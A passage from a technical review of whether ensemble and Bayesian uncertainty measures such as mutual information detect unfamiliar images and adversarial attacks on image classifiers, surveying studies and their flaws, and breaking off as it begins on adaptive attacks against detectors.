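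Li and colleagues show that a classifier can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly uncertain about them even though they are familiar. When the researchers used only such photographs as the familiar cases, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones fell to about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet images, so detection was close to guessing. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

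D'Angelo and Henning show that Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that disagreement between ensemble members would do better than these scores, which came from single networks. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, g and h, which give different predictions for every input. Once a few observations have shown that g is right, there is no epistemic uncertainty about any input, however far it lies from the data.

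Their opposite example is a Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. A kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The common RBF kernel makes this depend only on the distance between the inputs:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²),

where l sets the scale. With one noise-free observation, the remaining variance at distance d from it is 1 − exp(−d²/l²). This is zero at the observation, 0.632 at a distance of l and 0.9999 at a distance of 3l. Uncertainty therefore does grow with distance from the data, as the usual assumption requires, but only because the kernel makes it do so.

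Neural networks don't generally have such a kernel. A Bayesian network with infinitely wide layers is equivalent to a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning used this equivalence to study inference without the approximations that deep networks usually need. For common architectures, the resulting uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with HMC, gave consistent results. Some less common designs, such as networks with cosine units, approximate the RBF kernel.

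D'Angelo and Henning also argue that detection may conflict with generalisation. A prior that helps networks extend a pattern correctly beyond their training data also makes their predictions agree there, which removes the disagreement that a detector relies on.

Li and colleagues also argue that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior settles on one set of parameters and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They trained a last layer with a Laplace approximation to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network.

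The argument is sound for models that familiar data can determine completely, such as a linear layer on fixed features, but weaker for more flexible models. If two networks agree on every possible digit but differ on boots, training on more digits can't determine which is right, so a posterior that includes both will remain uncertain about boots. How much of this diversity real ensembles keep is an empirical question, and epistemic collapse suggests that large ones may not keep much.

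### What an ideal detector would compute

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the difference between the two questions precise. If familiar inputs have density p_id(x) and unfamiliar ones p_ood(x), the best possible score is the ratio

p_ood(x) / p_id(x).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score detects more unfamiliar inputs than the likelihood ratio at the same false-alarm rate. This ratio doesn't involve class labels or prediction loss, but mutual information estimates what Paplhám and colleagues call regret, the extra prediction loss that comes from not knowing the right model.

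Even perfect knowledge of the familiar inputs isn't enough to compute the ratio. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones are drawn from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio rises with the number, so the number itself is the best score, with an AUROC of 0.921. A detector built from the exact first curve alone, which flags improbable numbers, would rank them by their distance from 0. Its AUROC is only 0.855, because it also flags familiar numbers far below 0. Building the better detector requires knowing whether unfamiliar inputs will tend to be higher or lower than familiar ones, and in practice nobody knows that in advance.

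Poor detection results are evidence against using mutual information to detect unfamiliar inputs in general, but not necessarily against using it to measure missing knowledge. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner and the classifier still reads its images correctly, the images are unfamiliar but the regret is low, so there may be no reason to flag them.

Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labeled, treating the spread of those labels as the true class probabilities. The methods ranked very differently on identifying regret than on detection, and some were among the best on one task and among the worst on another. A good detection score is therefore not a reliable sign that a method measures epistemic uncertainty well in the sense of regret.

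### Comparison with feature-based detectors

The main alternative is to ignore the class probabilities and examine the network's internal representation of an input. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, measures the distance from this representation to the closest ones in the training data. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) compared this detector and the Mahalanobis distance with ensembles that share one network and differ only in their last layer. These are some of its AUROCs for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data ("near") and ones that differ more obviously ("far"):

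| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.934 |
| Highest class probability, one network | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.820 | 0.920 |
| EPKL, last-layer ensemble | 0.817 | 0.870 |
| Mutual information, last-layer ensemble | 0.812 | 0.858 |

Both measures of disagreement did worse than the highest class probability of a single network, which takes almost no computation. They looked even worse when the threshold was set to get 95% of the positive cases right. EPKL then got every negative case wrong, and mutual information got 90% of them wrong. The nearest-neighbour score got 43% wrong on near images and 22% on far ones. A detector can therefore have an AUROC of 0.870 and be useless at the threshold an operator would want.

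Ensembles of complete networks may do better. In the ImageNet benchmark in *probly*, which also used near and far images, deep ensembles clearly beat a single network. Evidential models, in which one network is trained to output a distribution over predictions, were among the worst. But the benchmark used each method's epistemic measure as the score, so it doesn't show whether total uncertainty would have worked better.

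Feature-based detectors aren't reliably better either. Mucsányi and colleagues tested detection on ImageNet photographs with mild corruptions. The Mahalanobis distance did best, but they had tuned it on those same corruptions, and its lead vanished at the next level of severity. Mukhoti and colleagues' density method, a similar approach, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. Among the ensemble-like methods, the best score was often not a measure of disagreement. An ensemble with separate output layers on a shared network lost its whole advantage over an ordinary network when mutual information replaced its best score.

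Internal features can also fail for the same reason that class probabilities do. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. To find out how well any feature-based detector could do, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar ImageNet-style images, which gave it information that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on the hardest collection, and the best practical detector did considerably worse.

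## Why might an adversarial input look uncertain to an ensemble?

An adversarial image can look ordinary to a person and still make ensemble members disagree. The usual explanation is that natural images occupy a small region of the space of possible images, and an attack pushes an image outside that region, where the training data don't constrain the members' predictions and the members therefore predict different things.

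Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, tested an early version of this argument on MNIST. They limited the argument to certain attacks, because an attack that searches for the smallest change needed to fool the classifier can keep the image close to natural ones. Smith and Gal based their case for mutual information on the same argument.

### Do attacks leave the region of natural images?

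Researchers call this region the data manifold, and it has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, although each photograph has 3,072 numbers. Most changes an attacker could make to the pixels therefore move the photograph off the manifold.

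The premise is hard to check on photographs, because nobody knows exactly where their manifold lies. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, instead drew curves from a known formula and trained a network on 66 million of them to tell whether a curve crosses itself. The network classified 98.75% of new curves correctly. An attack on the pixels cut this to 12.86%. An attack that could change only the numbers in the formula, and so always produced a genuine curve, cut it to 94.8%, and the errors tended to be on curves that people also find hard. When they added random noise to the training images, which in effect widens the manifold, accuracy under the pixel attack rose to 92.84%.

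Other evidence is more mixed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) found that ordinary adversarial images almost always leave the manifold, and that on-manifold ones exist but are much harder to find. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found instead that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. It only approximated the manifold, so some of its on-manifold images may have left the real one. In *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), a network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, and an attack that never left the sphere still found errors.

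The first premise seems right for most ordinary attacks, but it isn't true of every possible attack. It also doesn't explain why networks are so easy to fool. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone may not be enough to explain this, and leaves open how the data and the network's architecture contribute.

### Do the members disagree outside it?

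Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, works out the disagreement exactly for a simple linear model. Each member's output is a weighted sum of the input values, and there are more weights than training examples. The members start from random weights with standard deviation α. Training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, so in all other directions each member keeps its random starting values. The variance of the members' outputs for an input x is then

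α²‖x⊥‖²,

where x⊥ is the part of x that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce.

This supports the second and third premises, but it also shows two weaknesses. The amount of disagreement depends on α, which is set before training, and it matches the correct epistemic variance only if α equals the spread of the prior. The disagreement is also small for small perturbations. If a genuine image has no unconstrained part and an attacker adds η, the variance is α²‖η⊥‖², so halving the perturbation cuts the variance to a quarter. Deep networks can amplify small changes, which is why attacks work, but the ensemble's members won't necessarily amplify them differently.

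Ensemble members can agree even when the data don't determine the answer. Young trained eight networks on a problem where the right prediction was either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), and the available data didn't show which. An ensemble that reflected this uncertainty would contain both predictions, like ensemble B, and have a mutual information of 0.368. Training instead pushed every network towards (0.5, 0.5), the safest single prediction, and the measured mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035. This result applies to networks trained across many versions of a problem, whereas a deep ensemble trained on one dataset is closer to the linear case.

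Smith and Gal looked for the predicted disagreement in dropout networks trained on MNIST, using two kinds of blend between pairs of digits. The first averages their pixels, which gives something like a double exposure that resembles no real digit. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Decoding the average of two codes gives a single shape partway between the digits, which may be ambiguous but still looks handwritten.

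Entropy rose for both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information rose to a clear peak for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant for the code blends. The midpoints of 3,000 random pairs showed the same difference. We would expect this from the argument, provided that the autoencoder's images stay close to the manifold. But a pixel blend changes an image far more than an attacker would, and the blends weren't designed to fool the network. The experiment therefore shows that mutual information can rise when an image leaves the manifold, but it doesn't show that mutual information rises for adversarial inputs.

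### Holes in the uncertainty

Smith and Gal encoded each image as just two numbers, so they could map the network's uncertainty. Mutual information was low near the training digits, as it should be. But there were also "holes" far from any training digit, where the dropout network confidently classified meaningless shapes, including one it classified as a 2.

Gal and Smith (2018) compared dropout with HMC in a companion paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. HMC gave nonzero mutual information in places where dropout gave none. They used the holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. It searches the map for points that are far from the training data but have low mutual information, then decodes them into images. Of 15 images made this way, about three quarters received a class probability above 0.9.

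The likely cause is that dropout samples stay close to one trained network and share its mistakes. Smith and Gal therefore trained several dropout networks from different random starts and pooled their predictions, which filled many of the holes. Gal and Smith measured how much this helps against the momentum iterative method (MIM), an iterative attack like PGD that also carries over momentum from earlier steps. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.1, the attack changed the label of 37% of images for one dropout network and 26% for four combined. With a budget of 0.175, the figures were 91% and 79%.

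### When an attack makes the members agree

The main objection to this argument is that an attack that produces a confident wrong prediction also limits mutual information, which can't exceed the total uncertainty. With two classes, mutual information is at most 0.056 if the mean prediction gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, and at most 0.008 if it gives 0.999. A genuine but smudged digit for which two members predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) has a mutual information of 0.020, so it would look more suspicious than an adversarial image classified wrongly with a probability of 0.999.

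This cap does not apply to EPKL, which is 0.119 in ensemble D even though the mean prediction is 99% confident. It is that high only because one member's prediction is far more confident than the other's. If the attack instead moves both members to similar confident predictions, as in ensemble C, every measure of disagreement is close to zero.

When an ensemble is confident in the wrong class, its members' probabilities can't differ much. Suppose five members give the wrong class a mean probability of 0.99. Their shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.05, so every member gives that class at least 0.95. The attacker has fooled all of them, and EPKL can be large only if their tiny probabilities for the other classes differ by large factors.

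Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. Young's linear model may explain why. In this model, each ensemble member's trained weights are the sum of a shared part fixed by the data and a random part unique to that member. A perturbation that exploits one member's random part creates disagreement because it hardly affects the others, while a perturbation along the shared part moves every output equally and adds no disagreement. Averaging many members mostly cancels the random parts, so an attack on the average will tend to follow the shared part.

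*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a more general result. Under assumptions about how the data arise, it gives a lower bound on the share of inputs for which some small perturbation fools a classifier. If the same perturbation must fool two classifiers, the bound falls by only 2δ, where δ is the share of inputs on which they disagree. For two accurate networks that disagree on 1% of inputs, the bound falls by two percentage points. Ensemble members also differ in how well their adversarial images transfer, and *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) points out that an attacker could use the member whose images transfer best to fool the whole ensemble.

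Ensemble members can still disagree when an adversarial input fools all of them. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) reports that different networks often assign the same adversarial image to different wrong classes, which would leave plenty of disagreement to detect. This doesn't help when there are only two classes, since every fooled member must then choose the same one, and it helps less when the attacker targets a particular class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang et al., 2019) measured how well attacks transfer between ensemble members on CIFAR-10, with and without a target class, and reduced transfer in both cases by training the members to differ.

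### A theorem about ideal networks

Gal and Smith proved that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. They count only confident predictions as adversarial. Either the network confidently classifies an input that is far from the training data, or a small change to a confidently classified input produces a confident prediction of a different class. "Confident" can mean, for example, a probability above 0.9. The theorem has two conditions:

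- The network fits the training data perfectly and ignores every change that doesn't affect the right label, such as shifting a digit slightly to one side.
- Its mutual information is above a fixed threshold everywhere except close to the training inputs and their label-preserving variants.

In the proof for two classes, the prediction stays confident and correct close to a training input because the network's output is continuous. Everywhere else, mutual information is above the threshold of 0.325, which is the entropy of (0.9, 0.1). Total uncertainty is at least as large as mutual information, so it is also above 0.325, and neither class can have a probability above 0.9. The objection relies on the same inequality to show that a confident prediction must have low mutual information.

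Ideal Bayesian inference is supposed to provide the second condition. The networks it averages agree on the training inputs but can differ elsewhere, so their average should become less confident further from those inputs. The theorem assumes that this happens fast enough, and Gal and Smith acknowledge that they haven't proved such a network exists. This assumption is very strong because it comes close to stating the conclusion. D'Angelo and Henning found that exact inference need not make uncertainty follow the training data, which is a reason to doubt the assumption for common architectures.

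Gal and Smith use their first condition to explain the spheres example. The label there depends only on distance from the centre, so a network that is invariant to rotation needs one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both. On this view, errors on the manifold occur because the network lacks an invariance that the data have. Nobody can list all the changes to a photograph that leave its label the same, but Gal and Smith take low test error as a sign that networks learn enough of these invariances.

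### Networks close to the ideal, and ordinary ones

To approximate ideal inference, Gal and Smith used HMC on artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They generated these images from a known distribution, so they could calculate how probable each one was. Images became less probable as an attack on an ordinary network progressed, and HMC's mutual information was higher for less probable images. They then attacked both kinds of network with MIM and compared the results with random noise of the same size:

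| Budget | Network | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% |

The attack did little more damage to the HMC network than noise did. With the larger budget, the average entropy on attacked images was 0.59 for HMC and 0.03 for the ordinary network, which was confidently wrong. But noise alone raised HMC's entropy to 0.53, so the uncertainty was mostly a response to any departure from the training images. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi et al., 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which HMC networks also tended to be uncertain about adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues note that the earlier experiment used simplified, synthetic data.

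The attack may have been too weak. Gal and Smith drew a new network from HMC for every gradient calculation, so each step targeted one random network rather than the average prediction. When Feng and colleagues attacked the average of ten samples at each step, an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.26% to 0.57%, while an ordinary network's fell to 1.10%. That attack had a budget of 0.3, but on clothing pictures a budget of 0.1 cut HMC's accuracy to 6.73%. Low accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows wrong labels as long as the network is uncertain about them, but it does show that near-ideal inference doesn't keep the labels right.

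Larger networks are further from the ideal. HMC is too slow for most of them, and the network Feng and colleagues sampled had only 100,000 parameters. Gal and Smith think the second condition is the main difficulty, because approximate methods such as dropout don't raise uncertainty fast enough away from the data.

Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. The resulting images still looked like noise to a person, and they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. A single network can therefore be confident about images almost anywhere in the space. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble removes that confidence only if its members assign those images to different classes.

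## How well do the measures detect attacks that ignore the detector?

An attacker who only wants a wrong label and ignores the detector is the easiest to catch. Three studies from 2017 found that uncertainty usually rises under such attacks. Later tests showed that the result depends on how far the attack continues after the label changes and which networks it targets.

### The first results

Li and Gal trained small dropout networks on MNIST and drew ten predictions for each image. They attacked with FGSM, changing pixels by up to half their range, and measured the entropy of the mean prediction. An ordinary network became confidently wrong, misreading a 7 that a person could still easily recognise. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but their entropy kept rising as the changes grew larger. Li and Gal took this as a sign that epistemic uncertainty could identify adversarial images,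 although they had measured total uncertainty.

The choice of attack explains part of the rise. Their version of FGSM lowered the probability of the predicted class without promoting any particular alternative, so it tended to spread probability across the classes. They also ran a targeted attack that altered images of other digits in small steps to get them classified as 0. After 40 steps, the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. When they became confident, the image had come to look like a zero, and a person might well have classified it as one too.

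*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared four approximate Bayesian methods on MNIST, including dropout and variational inference. It also used FGSM, but with three scores: the entropy of the mean prediction, mutual information and the variation ratio. The variation ratio is the share of members that don't vote for the most popular class, so it is 0.3 if seven of ten members agree. All three scores were much higher for attacked images than for clean ones.

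When Rawat and colleagues added random noise to the test digits, uncertainty rose in much the same way as under attack, though accuracy fell more slowly. They suggested that the networks treat both kinds of image as lying far from the training data. This supports the idea that attacks push images off the data manifold, but it also means that a detector could raise false alarms on grainy photos.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, included noisy images among the cases that a detector should leave alone. They used the variance of the softmax output over 50 dropout passes, and tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers with FGSM and three other attacks:

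- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, like PGD.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels at a time until the network predicts a chosen class.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem for a small perturbation, and the version used here also changes only a limited number of pixels.

One version of BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued well past that point. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that had higher variance than their originals.

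| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2 | 74.7 |
| BIM, stopped when the label changed | 99.2 | 83.4 |
| BIM, continued past that point | 60.7 | 4.0 |
| JSMA | 98.7 | 93.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5 | 92.9 |

Feinman and colleagues concluded that attacks generally raise uncertainty. This is true of every row except the longer BIM attack, which lowered the variance of 96% of the CIFAR-10 images and moved them about 4.5 times as far from their originals as the shorter version did. If uncertainty grew with distance from the training data, the longer attack should have produced the more uncertain images. An image just past the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another, is uncertain because the two classes have similar probabilities there. Further steps make the wrong class more probable, and the dropout samples then consistently predict that class.

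Their second score, which estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an input in the network's last hidden layer, still worked on these images. Density fell for 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images that the longer BIM attack produced, so they had moved away from the training data even though the dropout samples agreed. Over all attacks, a detector that combined the two scores had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on house numbers. Because the detector used both scores, these figures are weak evidence of how well uncertainty alone detects attacks. The detector also learned from examples of the same attacks, and an attack designed against it later defeated it.

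### Cats and dogs

By 2018, most of the evidence came from small images such as handwritten digits, and researchers had used several uncertainty measures without comparing them carefully. Smith and Gal therefore tested total uncertainty against mutual information on full-size photographs of cats and dogs. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet (a common type of image classifier) pretrained on ImageNet with a dropout layer followed by a new output layer. At test time they ran each photograph through the network 20 times with dropout on. Dropout affected only the new part of the network, so all 20 passes used the same features.

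The attacks were a single-step fast gradient attack, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), with budgets of 5 and 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The table gives each score's AUROC and the percentage of the dropout network's labels that the attack changed.

| Attack and budget | Entropy, ordinary network | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout | Labels changed |
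|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% |
| MIM, 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% |
| Fast gradient, 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% |
| BIM, 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 91.7% |
| MIM, 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 90.7% |
| Fast gradient, 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 54.7% |

An AUROC of 0.071 means that a random attacked photograph had higher entropy than a random unattacked one only 7.1% of the time, so the network's predictions were nearly always more confident for the attacked photograph. Smith and Gal suggested that many of the unattacked photographs had high entropy because they were ambiguous to the network, and that the attacks pushed predictions towards confidence in the wrong class.

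They concluded that only mutual information gave a useful score, but the test doesn't show that it contained more information about the attack than entropy did. For BIM with a budget of 5, flagging the photographs with the lowest entropy would have given an AUROC of 0.929, well above the 0.728 for mutual information. This rule would be impractical, because most clear photographs also have low entropy and an attacker could avoid it by stopping near the decision boundary.

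When Smith and Gal kept only the attacked photographs whose labels had changed, mutual information detected the single-step attack no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.497 for the smaller budget and 0.491 for the larger. BIM with a budget of 5 changed 90.0% of the labels with dropout switched on and 75.7% with it off, which doesn't support their claim that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones.

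The main result is also surprising because the attacked photographs had very low entropy, which must have kept their mutual information low too. They could still have ranked above genuine photographs if the dropout samples agreed almost perfectly on the genuine ones. For instance, ensemble C from the earlier examples has far less total uncertainty than ensemble A but slightly more mutual information. Re-examining the code revealed a simpler explanation.

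### What was wrong with the test

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three errors.

One error concerned batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside a network. During training it uses the average and spread of the current batch of images, but at test time it should use fixed values. The code left it in training mode and processed clean, noisy and attacked photographs in separate batches. A photograph's score could therefore depend on which group it belonged to, and the detector may have relied on this difference rather than on any effect of the attack itself.

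Another error damaged the noisy photographs. Their pixel values ranged from about 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This removed nearly all the detail and made the photographs almost identical. Their mutual information was therefore very small, so the detector accepted them easily.

A simplified case shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the unattacked photographs are noisy, and every one of them has lower mutual information than every attacked photograph. Suppose also that mutual information can't distinguish clean photographs from attacked ones at all. The AUROC is then

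½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75.

A detector that can't tell attacked photographs from clean ones would therefore score slightly higher than the reported 0.728. The noisy photographs could have produced the result even if the detector couldn't recognize attacks, but this isn't certain because Feng and colleagues don't report how much each error contributed.

The remaining error weakened the attack. Standard attack software expects a network's raw outputs and applies softmax to them before calculating the loss. A Bayesian classifier averages class probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. Applying softmax a second time flattens the prediction. With two classes, even (1, 0) becomes (0.731, 0.269), so the software calculates the loss as if the network's confidence could never exceed about 73%. The resulting gradients are no longer an accurate guide to raising the loss.

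After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues attacked the same kind of network again and used selective prediction to test the detector. If the detector worked, accuracy would rise as it rejected more attacked photographs. With a ten-step attack, accuracy stayed essentially flat, no better than if photographs were rejected at random. With a 40-step attack, the detector tended to reject clean photographs before attacked ones. Mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty in either case.

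There is no corrected AUROC to compare with 0.728, but the original test is no longer evidence that mutual information detects adversarial inputs. The negative result is also narrow, because it comes from 20 versions of one network that differ only in the last layer. Their predictions can vary less than those of separately trained networks.

Feng and colleagues found the same softmax error in all the earlier work on Bayesian robustness that they re-examined. Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) had reported that networks sampled with HMC kept 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. After Feng and colleagues fixed the error and some numerical problems that had reduced many gradients to zero, accuracy fell to 2.19%. These results show how easily a faulty attack can make a network look robust, although the experiments tested the predicted labels rather than detection.

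### Results for other Bayesian methods

Feng and colleagues also ran detection tests on networks trained with HMC, dropout, standard variational inference over weights, and function-space variational inference, which works with the functions those weights produce. Half the images in each test set were clean and half were attacked. As in their accuracy tests, the attacks targeted the average of ten predictions, with the same budgets for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

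They summarised each detector by its average selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the accepted images averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, random rejection gives 50%. They give the best and worst possible values as 87.5% and 12.5%, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly as the detector rejects more images. It follows a curve, so the limits are about 85% and 15%. When the classifier still gets some attacked images right, both random rejection and a good detector score higher. The column for guessing under FGSM is therefore the average of the reported clean and attacked accuracies.

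| Data | Method | Guessing, FGSM | Detector, FGSM | Detector, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 60 | 86.7 | 63.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 55 | 83.3 | 24.6 |
| MNIST | Variational, weights | 51 | 75.0 | 35.3 |
| MNIST | Variational, functions | 71 | 88.5 | 38.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 63 | 76.2 | 47.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 56 | 75.3 | 31.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational, weights | 53 | 62.0 | 30.7 |
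| Fashion-MNIST | Variational, functions | 58 | 69.6 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 60 | 77.0 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, weights | 66 | 82.4 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, functions | 69 | 85.2 | 20.8 |

Under FGSM, every detector did better than guessing, by 9 to 29 percentage points. This agrees with the early studies, which relied heavily on that attack. Under PGD, all but one of the detectors did worse than guessing, which gives about 50% in every row. PGD lowered uncertainty by making the wrong answer more probable, even though lowering uncertainty was not part of its objective.

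The exception was HMC on MNIST, with 63.2%. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, which is fair as a judgement of their practical value, but this detector still gave some warning. HMC also beat the other methods on Fashion-MNIST, though it was still slightly worse than guessing. Both results fit the argument that networks closer to ideal Bayesian inference should be more uncertain away from the training data. However, the effect is too weak to rely on, even for these small networks.

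These results are for total uncertainty only. Feng and colleagues didn't test mutual information here because it had shown no advantage on cats and dogs. That leaves open whether mutual information would have worked better with other methods or with separately trained networks.

### Why the best measure depends on the attack

Schweighofer and colleagues compared a wider set of measures using ensembles of ten separately trained networks. They attacked a single network with FGSM and PGD, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They attacked only images that the network classified correctly and kept the attacked versions that fooled it. They then tested how well each measure separated these versions from the originals.

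Under FGSM, measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty calculated from the whole ensemble detected attacks best. Epistemic measures did worse, much as they had on images from other datasets. Under PGD, epistemic measures did best. The entropy of the attacked network's own prediction rose under FGSM but fell under PGD. The entropy of the mean prediction rose under both attacks, though only slightly under PGD.

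Invented predictions for two classes show how this can happen. In each row, the ensemble has ten members and the first class is correct. On the clean image, every member predicts (0.9, 0.1). After a single step of an attack on one member, that member predicts (0.4, 0.6) and the other nine predict (0.6, 0.4). After many steps, the attacked member predicts (0.001, 0.999) and the others predict (0.8, 0.2). In the last row, the attack targets the ensemble's average and brings every member to (0.01, 0.99).

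| Image | Attacked network's entropy | Average member entropy | Total | Mutual information | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| One step against one network | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.680 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| Many steps against one network | 0.008 | 0.451 | 0.593 | 0.142 | 0.596 |
| Many steps against the average | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

The single step moves the input just past the attacked network's decision boundary and close to those of the other networks. Each of the ten predictions becomes more spread out, so the entropies roughly double. But the predictions remain similar to one another, so mutual information hardly changes and an epistemic measure has little to detect.

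Many attack steps make the attacked network almost certain of the wrong class. The other nine networks change less, because the attack didn't use their gradients, and they still favour the correct class. Mutual information rises to 0.142. The average entropy also rises, but only to 0.451, which an ordinary ambiguous image could easily exceed. Clean images on which the networks strongly disagree are probably less common, so the epistemic measures rank the attacked images better. Feature sharing may explain why the same kind of attack went undetected in the corrected cats-and-dogs test, where no member had been trained separately from the others.

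Schweighofer and colleagues also tried treating low uncertainty as the sign of a PGD attack. The attacked network's own entropy was then the best score, just as reversing the entropy score would have helped on cats and dogs. They point out that this method relies on knowing that the attack made the network very confident, and that an attacker could defeat it by keeping the entropy near its original value. The reversed score would also fail under FGSM, which raises entropy, so a detector that flags only high or only low entropy can catch at most one of these two attacks.

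### Attacking one network or all of them

The favourable PGD result depends on nine networks that the attacker did not target. In the example, the mean prediction still gives the correct class a probability of 0.72, so an ensemble that predicts with its mean would have classified the image correctly. The attack still counts as successful in the test because it fooled the one network it targeted. Detecting such an attack is useful if that network makes the decisions and the others only monitor it. The result is much weaker evidence about an ensemble that predicts with its mean, because a successful attacker would have to change that mean.

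Schweighofer and colleagues expected similar results from attacking the average, since adversarial images often transfer between networks with similar architectures. They didn't test this, and there is a good reason to doubt it. Let pᵢ be the probability that member i gives the correct class, and let Jᵢ = −ln pᵢ be its loss. Rawat and colleagues showed that the gradient of the average prediction's loss is

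∇J = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇Jᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ.

Each member's gradient is weighted in proportion to the probability that member still gives the correct class. After many steps against one network in the example, that network's weight would be 0.001/7.201, or about 0.01%, and the other nine would share the rest. An attacker who then switched to attacking the average prediction would direct nearly all further effort at the networks whose disagreement reveals the attack.

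If those networks also become confident in the wrong class, the ensemble ends up in the last row of the table, where no score is higher than for the clean image. The PGD results of Feng and colleagues are consistent with this, because their attacks targeted the average and usually made predictions more certain for attacked images than for clean ones. However, their networks were samples from approximate posteriors, and separately trained networks may be harder to make agree, especially when there are several wrong classes.

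## What happens when the attacker also targets the uncertainty estimate?

The attackers in the last section wanted a wrong label and ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that gets both a wrong label and a low uncertainty score. Researchers judge detectors by these adaptive attacks because a detector has to work on every image within the perturbation budget. Attackers who ignore the detector find only a few of those images, and a high detection rate on them doesn't show that the detector would catch the rest.

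### The dropout detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten recently proposed detectors, including the two scores of Feinman and colleagues. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but has no access to the trained detector. The fully informed attacker could evade all ten.

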